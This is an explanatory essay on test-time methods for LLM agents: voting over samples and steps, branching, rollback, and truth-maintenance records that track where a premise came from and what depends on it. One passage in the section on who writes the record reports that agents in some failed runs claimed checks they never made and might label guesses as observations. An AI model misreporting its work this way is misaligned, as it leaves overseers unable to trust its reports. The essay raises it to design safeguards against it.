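Voting over complete samples goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The method, self-consistency, has a model write many solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. This should help because correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. With 40 samples per problem, Google's PaLM 540B solved 74.4% of the GSM8K word problems, up from 56.5% with one solution at temperature 0.

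Self-consistency would also have corrected GPT-3.5's answer about the actress, because most samples didn't repeat the greedy answer's mistake and the right name was the most common answer. But it can't help a model that never finds the right answer. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, scored 0% on joining the last letters of words, with or without self-consistency.

Suppose there are two possible answers and each of five independent samples is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

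P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers. If p is 0.7, they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. If p is 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to about 32%, or to about 2% with 101 samples.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general result that, as the number of samples grows, the right answer's chance of beating a wrong one approaches 100% if the model gives the right answer more often, and 0% if the model gives it less often. With many possible answers, 40% can be enough to win, for example against four wrong answers at 15% each. The bucket example has only one wrong answer, so the errors can't be split among several.

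### Why agreement isn't proof

The rise from 70% to 84% assumes that the model has a 70% chance of answering this particular question correctly. Voting is likely to help less if 70% is an average over many questions. Suppose the model has a 90% chance on three quarters of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Five votes bring these to about 99% and 1%, so overall accuracy rises only to about 75%, and more votes can't raise it above that. Each sample is a separate random draw, but they all come from the same weights and prompt, so a question that misleads the model in one sample will probably mislead it in the others.

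*Odds Law* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of voters. If γ is the correlation between votes, n votes are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, judged by how much the vote share varies. In the example above γ is 0.57, so five votes are worth about 1.5 independent votes, and no number of votes is worth more than 1.75.

Reasoning can make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from two sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning switched on and off. He measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

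C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give answer a. If four of six wrong answers give one value and the other two give another, C is (12 + 2) / 30, or 0.47. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of competition mathematics problems, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

Voting still helps reasoning models. Across eight models on those mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned. But a unanimous vote can be wrong. Althoubi cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed, though he notes the study didn't record the exact model versions.

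Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That comparison favors the single model a little, since an operator may not know in advance which model is best. Still, for 98.4% of questions at least one model gave the right answer, and the majority vote missed many of those answers.

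### Choosing among complete runs

Agent runs are harder to compare than answers to exam questions. Two correct patches may have no line in common, so a harness can't just count identical patches. Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that self-consistency needs a fixed set of possible answers, or some other way to tell whether two outputs agree.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated runs on 496 tasks that involved searching the web, writing code, reasoning over long documents and using other tools. The agents had to choose from all the tools without being told what kind of task they faced. Going from one run to four raised pass@k, the share of tasks with at least one success, by about half on average. But the agents couldn't reliably pick out the successful runs. Majority voting and a knockout between pairs of runs both scored well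 below pass@k, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number of runs grew. The gap remained in tests of two models with up to 16 runs on coding and tool-use tasks.

GPT-5 generally did worse as an outside judge than the models did when judging their own runs. Li and colleagues suggest that models find their own solutions easier to assess. But the researchers scored these judgements only on correct runs, so GPT-5 may have scored lower just because it was stricter.

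Choosing the best attempt is much easier when software can score the results. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on a puzzle about packing shapes tightly, where a harness can keep the best solution found so far. Given 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and beat ten short sessions by 355. (Elo is the chess rating system, and these gaps correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.) Restarting helped on this puzzle only when each session was long enough to make progress. The retries guided by final confidence use the model's own rating instead of a software score.

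### Voting at each step

A harness can also hold a vote before every action, to correct mistakes before later steps build on them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that did this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves.

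Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

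P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The chance of a perfect run is P(step) raised to the power of the number of steps. The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, a perfect run has almost no chance with k = 1, a 35% chance with k = 2 and a 99.9% chance with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and MAKER made every move correctly. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

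The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but some weren't. If all errors were independent, a one-in-1,000 error rate would make both of the first two votes wrong on about one step in the whole task. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in them.

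MAKER took 18 votes on step 10,241. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto disk 2. Two of these answers proposed the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as rival candidates. If it had compared only the moves, the illegal move would have had more votes.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt contains all the information needed to work out the next move, the right answer is nearly always the most common one, and software can compare answers exactly. No move is carried out until the vote is over. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and that they tested only the execution of a given strategy, leaving the choice of strategy for later work. If an agent has to name the staging bucket without having seen the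 labels, dividing the task into smaller steps won't supply the missing information.

Sampling again helps less on websites. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b propose several actions at each step and carried out the one it proposed most often. The table shows the success rate and the average number of tokens per task.

| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
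|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, using ten times as many tokens raised the score by 4.4 percentage points. On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks on real websites, more votes made the agent perform worse. Lee and colleagues think the likely cause is vote splitting, in which similar actions with different wording divide the votes for a good choice. A language model grouped equivalent actions before the count, but it may have missed some. The Online-Mind2Web results come from a single run graded by another model, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

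Having the model read the candidates and choose one worked better than counting votes. With five candidates, it raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. But this extra call sometimes overruled a good action that nearly all the candidates had agreed on, so the final method, CATTS, makes the call only when the votes are split. CATTS beat majority voting with fewer tokens. However, it would not make the extra call for the delete command in the bucket example, where the votes agree because the candidates all contain the same guess.

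### Branching from an earlier point

Agentic Monte Carlo, or AMC, starts several runs and redistributes them partway through. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, train a small model to predict from an agent's current state how much reward it will go on to earn. The harness starts 15 runs in parallel. At chosen steps, it drops some of the runs with poor prospects and replaces them with copies of better ones, which then continue separately. A run's weight, which determines how likely the harness is to copy it, changes at each step according to

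wₜ = wₜ₋₁ · exp(V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) + r(sₜ₋₁) / β)

where V is the predicted value of a state, r is the reward already received and β controls how strongly rewards count. Suppose three runs have equal weights and no reward yet, and V rises by 1 in one run, stays the same in another and falls by 1 in the last. The harness then draws each new run from these three with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

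The table compares AMC with an ordinary run and with the best of 15 runs that never branch. WebShop and TextCraft are the earlier shopping and crafting tasks, and SciWorld is a set of science experiments described in text. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Task and model | One run | Best of 15 | AMC with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
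| SciWorld, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement over one run comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the one with the highest reward from the environment. Many real tasks have no such score. The effect of branching, which is the difference between the last two columns, is smaller and in one case negative. GPT-5.1 was already good at TextCraft, and Hwang and colleagues suspect that AMC dropped some runs that would have succeeded.

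AMC can also save money. On WebShop, GPT-4.1 mini with AMC cost an average of $0.14 and scored 0.49, while the best of 15 runs with GPT-5.1 cost $0.39 and scored 0.52.

A copied run keeps its premises, so if the harness drops every run that named bucket-b before any of them has read the labels, all 15 runs will continue with bucket-a. Branching therefore works best after the runs have gathered some evidence that distinguishes good premises from bad ones.

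Another approach keeps a single run and rolls it back when it gets stuck. In Yu, Yao and colleagues' *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a model reviews the run from time to time. If the run has gone wrong, the model looks for the latest checkpoint without the obstacle. The harness restores the environment and context to that checkpoint, then adds notes on what the abandoned attempt revealed. The notes must omit claims that the rollback has made false. In the bucket example, "bucket-a contains customer names" would remain useful, but "bucket-a is empty" would no longer be true.

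The agent using DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 67.9% of the science tasks without any recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. Going back to a chosen checkpoint also worked better than restarting from the beginning with the same kind of notes. The percentages are consistent with running each of 271 tasks once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

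Rolling back too readily may lower an agent's success rate. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per science task, compared with 0.9 times for the new method. Averaged over three benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 47.7% of the time with GA-Rollback and 62.9% with no recovery method.

### When an action has changed the world

A harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that changes outside the context are only partly reversible. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo. Some actions can't be exactly undone but can be acceptably remedied, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge, and others can't be undone or remedied. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that many search methods assume an agent can return to an earlier state, which it can't do after sending an email,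 making a financial trade or giving a patient medication.

Voting over complete runs can even make matters worse. If the agent in the bucket example guessed independently in each of five runs and carried out the deletion each time, there would be a 91% chance that both buckets ended up empty. In practice the runs wouldn't be independent, because the first run's deletion would affect the second. The agent might then find bucket-a empty and conclude that it still had to clear bucket-b.

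One solution is to give each attempt its own copy of the environment. *DeltaBox* (2026) can restore an isolated computing environment, including its files and memory, within milliseconds, and it saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's reply. *Planarian* (2026) extends saving, restoring and branching to remote services, including ones that offer no checkpoints of their own. These tools make it easier to repeat an attempt, but they can't undo effects outside the restored systems, such as someone having read an email the agent sent.

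A harness can also simulate the attempts. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), a simulator predicts what each tool would return, so the candidate runs change nothing real. The harness selects the run with the best predicted outcome. With GPT-5.4 on AppWorld's simulated apps, success rose from 52.3% with one candidate to 65.3% with 16. But a simulator has to predict the contents of files that nobody has read. If it has no information about which bucket is staging, it may fill in the same wrong answer as the agent.

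### Looking instead of sampling

Suppose the model's 60% probability for bucket-a is well calibrated, so that bucket-a is the staging bucket in 60% of such cases. Suppose also that reading the labels identifies the right bucket 95% of the time. The table shows how often each method would find the staging bucket.

| Method | Right bucket |
|---|---|
| One sample | 52% |
| Majority of five samples | 54% |
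| Majority of a very large number of samples | 60% |
| Reading the labels once | 95% |

One sample is right 52% of the time because the model sometimes picks the less likely bucket. Voting over unlimited samples removes that randomness, but a single answer at temperature 0 does too and costs far less. Neither adds information about the buckets. In the earlier example, reading the labels to get that information cost 5 cents, probably less than five complete runs.

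Sampling can still help the agent decide whether to read the labels. If the harness samples the sentence that names the bucket five times before the agent acts, which takes perhaps a hundred tokens, the samples will disagree 91% of the time. The harness could then have the agent read the labels. But if the model gave the wrong bucket a probability of 99%, all five samples would name it 95% of the time, and the harness would not detect the error.

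## Does recording the source of a premise help?

By the time an agent reads the labels and learns that bucket-b is the staging bucket, it may, for example, have concluded from its guess that the objects in bucket-a are test data and planned to delete them. If the agent then corrects only the sentence that names the bucket, the conclusion and the plan stay in the context, and nothing in their wording connects them to the guess.

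One proposal is to store each claim with its source (the user, a tool, an inference or a guess), the agent's confidence, the alternatives the agent did not choose, and links to whatever depends on the claim. If evidence refutes the claim, software can follow the links and withdraw everything based on it.

### Truth maintenance

Researchers in symbolic AI, where programs reason with explicit facts and rules, have built such records. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which works alongside a program that draws inferences. For each inference, the system stores a justification, which lists the beliefs that the inference used. It marks each belief as "in" (believed) or "out" (the system currently has no reason to believe it), so a belief marked "out" isn't necessarily false.

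To retract an assumption, the system marks it "out" and checks each belief whose justification includes it. A belief stays "in" if another justification for it still holds. Otherwise, the system marks it "out" too and checks the beliefs that depend on it. When two beliefs conflict, the system traces them back to the assumptions behind them and retracts one of those assumptions.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) shows how much work a program can save in a small search problem by recording what each result depends on. The program has to choose 0 or 1 for each of three variables, and every choice requires a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which undoes the most recent choice first, takes 14. With these records, the program needs only 6, because it no longer repeats old calculations or undoes choices that had nothing to do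 with the conflict.

De Kleer's own system goes further and keeps several possibilities open. It records each claim with the sets of assumptions under which the claim holds. "Delete the objects in bucket-a" would hold if bucket-a is staging, and "delete the objects in bucket-b" would hold if bucket-b is. The system stores the two assumptions together as a "nogood", a combination that can't be true, and rules out any conclusion that needs both. When the labels arrive, the system has nothing to retract and continues with the conclusions that fit.

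### A record for the two buckets

Suppose the agent has guessed the bucket but not yet deleted anything. The table shows what its record might contain and what happens when a tool result shows that bucket-b is staging.

| Line | Claim or plan | Source | Rests on | After the agent reads the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants the staging bucket cleared | User | – | Stands |
| 2 | Bucket-a contains 4,312 objects | Tool result | – | Stands |
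| 3 | The staging bucket is bucket-a (alternative: bucket-b) | Guess, 60% | – | Falls |
| 4 | The objects in bucket-a are test data | Inference | 3 | Falls |
| 5 | A nightly backup covers bucket-a | Tool result | – | Stands |
| 6 | Bucket-a needs no extra backup | Inference | 4 or 5 | Stands |
| 7 | Delete the 4,312 objects in bucket-a | Plan | 1, 2 and 3 | Falls |

The software withdraws line 3, then lines 4 and 7, which depend on it. The user's request still applies, and line 3 includes the alternative, so the agent can make a new plan for bucket-b.

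Line 6 still holds because the nightly backup is enough reason to believe it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) describes the general case. If a conclusion needed only A or B, and both were true, correcting A leaves it valid. Software that withdrew everything derived from the guess would discard a sound claim.

Language models often make this mistake themselves. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Every model started with the right choice before the researchers withdrew the priority. The models correctly switched 93.1% of the time when a different candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept the original candidate only 46.7% of the time when that candidate also had the highest score.

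Writing a brief reason first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. In a test with five of the models, an instruction to review the remaining evidence added 8.6 percentage points on this task, but only 3.2 on average across four tasks. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better. Still, software can do this step without error if the links are right.

### Carrying the alternatives forward

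Line 3 contains a probability and an alternative. LProp, Shi and colleagues' proposed method for passing doubt between steps, provides evidence on whether those two details are enough for a later step to revise the guess.

They split question answering into two stages. The first stage reads some private evidence and forms candidate answers. The second never sees that evidence, but receives the candidates and then new evidence in instalments. For each candidate i, the first stage passes on the answer itself, its probability, and a list of 64 numbers that condenses the model's internal activations for that answer. The second stage then updates the probabilities:

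w̃ᵢ = (1 − α) · bᵢ + α · pᵢ

wᵢ ∝ w̃ᵢ · exp(ρᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the inherited probability, pᵢ is the probability based on the new evidence, and α sets the balance between them. A small trained network computes the adjustment ρᵢ from the new evidence and the condensed activations. For yes/no questions, α is 0.

Suppose the agent inherits probabilities of 60% for bucket-a and 40% for bucket-b, then sees a file list containing customer names and adjusts their log probabilities by −1.5 and +1.5. After normalization, the probabilities become 7% and 93%. If the agent had inherited only bucket-a and a confidence score, it would have had no other candidate whose probability it could raise.

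In one recorded example, a statistics question whose correct answer was B, the first stage gave D a probability of 92% and B 5%. The probability of B rose to 77% after the second stage received a new derivation, and to 87% after a check of that derivation. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration.

LProp gave better answers than four other methods in all eight combinations of two models (Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B) and four sets of questions, by 0.3 to 12.1 points. Its uncertainty estimates were also the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. LProp used 61% fewer tokens on average than AUQ, which pauses to reflect, and 71% fewer than UProp, which samples extra runs.

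The comparison favours LProp somewhat. Shi and colleagues trained it for each combination on 512 to 4,096 questions, and the token counts don't include that training. They trained the other methods only where those methods required it. Three of the four were designed only to estimate uncertainty, so they added a step in which the model reflects on the estimate and answers again.

A separate test with Qwen3-8B, which varied what the first stage passed on, is more useful for designing a record. The table shows the share of correct answers.

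| Questions | Initial answers | Probabilities only | 128-token text summary | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 70.9% | 78.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts) | 65.2% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| HotpotQA | 47.9% | 47.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% |

Over all 2,306 questions, passing along the candidates with their probabilities added 77 correct answers, the text summary added 168, and full LProp added 203. Some of these gains came from the new evidence. But the differences suggest that a record should also include the evidence behind a guess, such as "bucket-a comes first in the list", because the alternatives and a confidence score alone leave out much of what a later step needs.

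LProp's main practical limitation is that it needs access to the model's activations, which users of many commercial models don't have. The text summary achieved most of the gain without that access. LProp also can't recover an answer missing from the original candidates, and it doesn't track which later claims relied on an answer, so it can't replace the links in the bucket record.

### Verdicts that outlive their reasons

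*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests such links in agents that publish software and other products. In one simulated history, an agent checks a library, a model that the library uses, and the key that signs the model, and all three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user says that someone has revoked the key, but doesn't mention the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks to publish the library. The agent's memory still contains the library's passing verdict, which was true when the agent saved it.

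The researchers' system, Tether, adds one field to each verdict, listing the exact versions it depends on. Before each request, software searches the whole memory for failures. If a passing verdict depends on something that has failed, even several links away, the software shows the verdict to the agent as unsettled, and the agent usually checks it again.

The table shows results for GPT-6 Luna on 2,903 items that a user asked it to publish. The middle column covers items that no longer passed because something they depended on had failed.

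| Memory | Share of those items published anyway | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| A-Mem, an existing memory system | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Separate facts, with every earlier verdict unsettled after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem was fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked almost everything. Without links, the agent often made mistakes even when the failure was in its context. When it relied on a stale verdict without rechecking it, it published the item 63% of the time if the failure was in its context and 98% of the time if the context contained nothing about the failure.

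These histories made the links easy to record, because users stated what an item depended on in the same message that asked for a check. Tether's agent published 9.4% of the failing items when users gave the dependencies one session before the check, and 22.1% when they gave them two sessions after it. Missing links caused nearly all of these errors. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

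*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies truth maintenance more directly to an assistant's memory. It marks each memory as active, in need of verification, useful only as history, or superseded. The assistant answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, but most of that advantage came from a separate step that compares the user's question with outdated facts. Without that step, errors on questions that assumed an outdated fact rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. When the software marked only the outdated memory, and not the memories that depended on it, total errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

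PACMI's links were supplied by hand. Each case had only six memories and the context had room for five entries, so the new evidence was usually in the model's context even without the links. Links should matter more when the evidence is far from the claims it undermines, as in the Tether experiment.

PACMI also keeps the text of a withdrawn memory. An alternative that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. Keeping the text also helps when an agent has to rebuild a withdrawn claim, because the agent samples again and might otherwise repeat the same guess. By contrast, *MemShift* (2026) notes that build systems, which recompile software when its source changes, benefit from invalidation because they rebuild deterministically.

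### Who writes the record?

If a model writes the record, it might enter "The staging bucket is bucket-a" as an observation even if it had only guessed. In some of the 95 failed runs discussed earlier, agents claimed to have made checks that they never made. A false source label could do more harm than a missing one, since the agent would have less reason to question the claim later.

The harness can prevent some of this because it runs the tools and has the exact text they returned. It can give every tool result an identifier and label a claim as observed only if the claim cites one. Tether has a softer version of this rule: it instructs the model that writes the memory to record a pass only if the checking tool returned it.

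The harness can easily confirm that a cited result exists, but judging whether the result supports the claim is harder. For example, the agent could cite the number of objects in bucket-a as evidence that bucket-a is staging. The identifier would be valid, even though the count doesn't show that. A premise can also be false when its source is labeled correctly, as when a search tool returned only the first of two matching reservations.

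Dependencies are even harder to record, because agents rarely state everything a claim rests on. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model translate each message into operations such as "observe", "hypothesize" and "revise", and ordinary software then maintains the links. On a logic benchmark, GPT-4o registered 4,355 of the 4,361 removals of a premise that mattered to the conclusion. On a scripted conversation between engineers fixing a system failure, it identified exactly the right operations in only 52% of turns, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 63%. These figures are rough because the conversation had just 13 turns and both models are old, but the drop suggests that natural conversation is much harder to translate.

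The harness could log everything the model had read when it made a claim, which would require no interpretation. *MemShift* cautions that such a log only approximates what the claim depended on. If an agent rereads its whole context at every step, each claim would seem to depend on nearly everything before it, and one wrong guess would invalidate most of the run.

Even so, too many links are usually safer than too few. In Tether, a false link causes an unnecessary check, while a missing one leaves a stale verdict in place. When the researchers randomly deleted 5%, 10% and 20% of the links, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the items with a failure further up the chain. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30% of such items when it both wrote the memory and acted on it, because it had missed links and failures.

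Links also help only once the system recognizes that a premise has failed. Wang, Wu and colleagues replayed 24 real security advisories for libraries in the Go programming language. When the user mentioned an advisory only incidentally and gave a range of affected versions, most of those versions stayed marked as passing in the memory. The agent then published about two-thirds of the directly affected items, with or without Tether. Similarly, a list of customer names would cause line 3 to be withdrawn only if the agent realized that a staging bucket shouldn't contain them.

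### What the record costs

Building a record can use many more tokens than the text it describes contains. In tests by He and colleagues, processing a 6,000-token stream of facts used 96,600 tokens, and a 32,000-token stream used 494,700. Each later question needed only 97 to 174 tokens of prompt. After about 16 questions, building and using the record took fewer tokens in total than rereading the whole stream for every question.

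Accuracy improved most where facts had changed. On questions that required combining several facts from a stream of updates, five models scored 64 to 74% with the record, compared with 4 to 13% when they searched the stream for relevant facts. The benchmark supplied the updates in structured form for this test, but extracting them with GPT-4o gave similar accuracy on the shorter streams. In open-ended conversations, the record raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249 when someone had revised a relevant premise, but made almost no difference otherwise (0.347 against 0.353). Keeping the record may therefore not be worthwhile for a short run with few corrections.

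The harness can store the record and follow the links, so the record doesn't have to take up space in the agent's context. When Wang, Wu and colleagues showed their agent the records behind each verdict, it used 55% more tokens and made somewhat fewer checks. It also published 2.6% of the items with a failure further up the chain, compared with 0.3% when it wasn't shown them.

### Before and after an action

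If the agent reads the labels only after deleting the objects, withdrawing lines 3 and 4 won't bring the objects back, but the record can help with the repair. The harness can use it to find every action that depended on the guess, stop any that are still pending, and alert the user. Line 5 also shows that there may be a backup to restore.

The record would be more useful before the deletion. When the agent requests the delete command, the harness could trace line 7 back to line 3, find a guess there, and refuse to run the command until a tool result or the user confirms which bucket is staging. This rule is stricter than ordinary truth maintenance, which would allow the deletion because it accepts an assumption until something refutes it. The rule would need only a correct label on line 3 and an intact link from line 7, not an accurate confidence score.

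Tether comes close to this rule, but it lets the agent decide whether to check again, and it can't mark a verdict as unsettled if the link is missing. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that when links may be incomplete, an agent should still verify everything if even one bad publication would be unacceptable.
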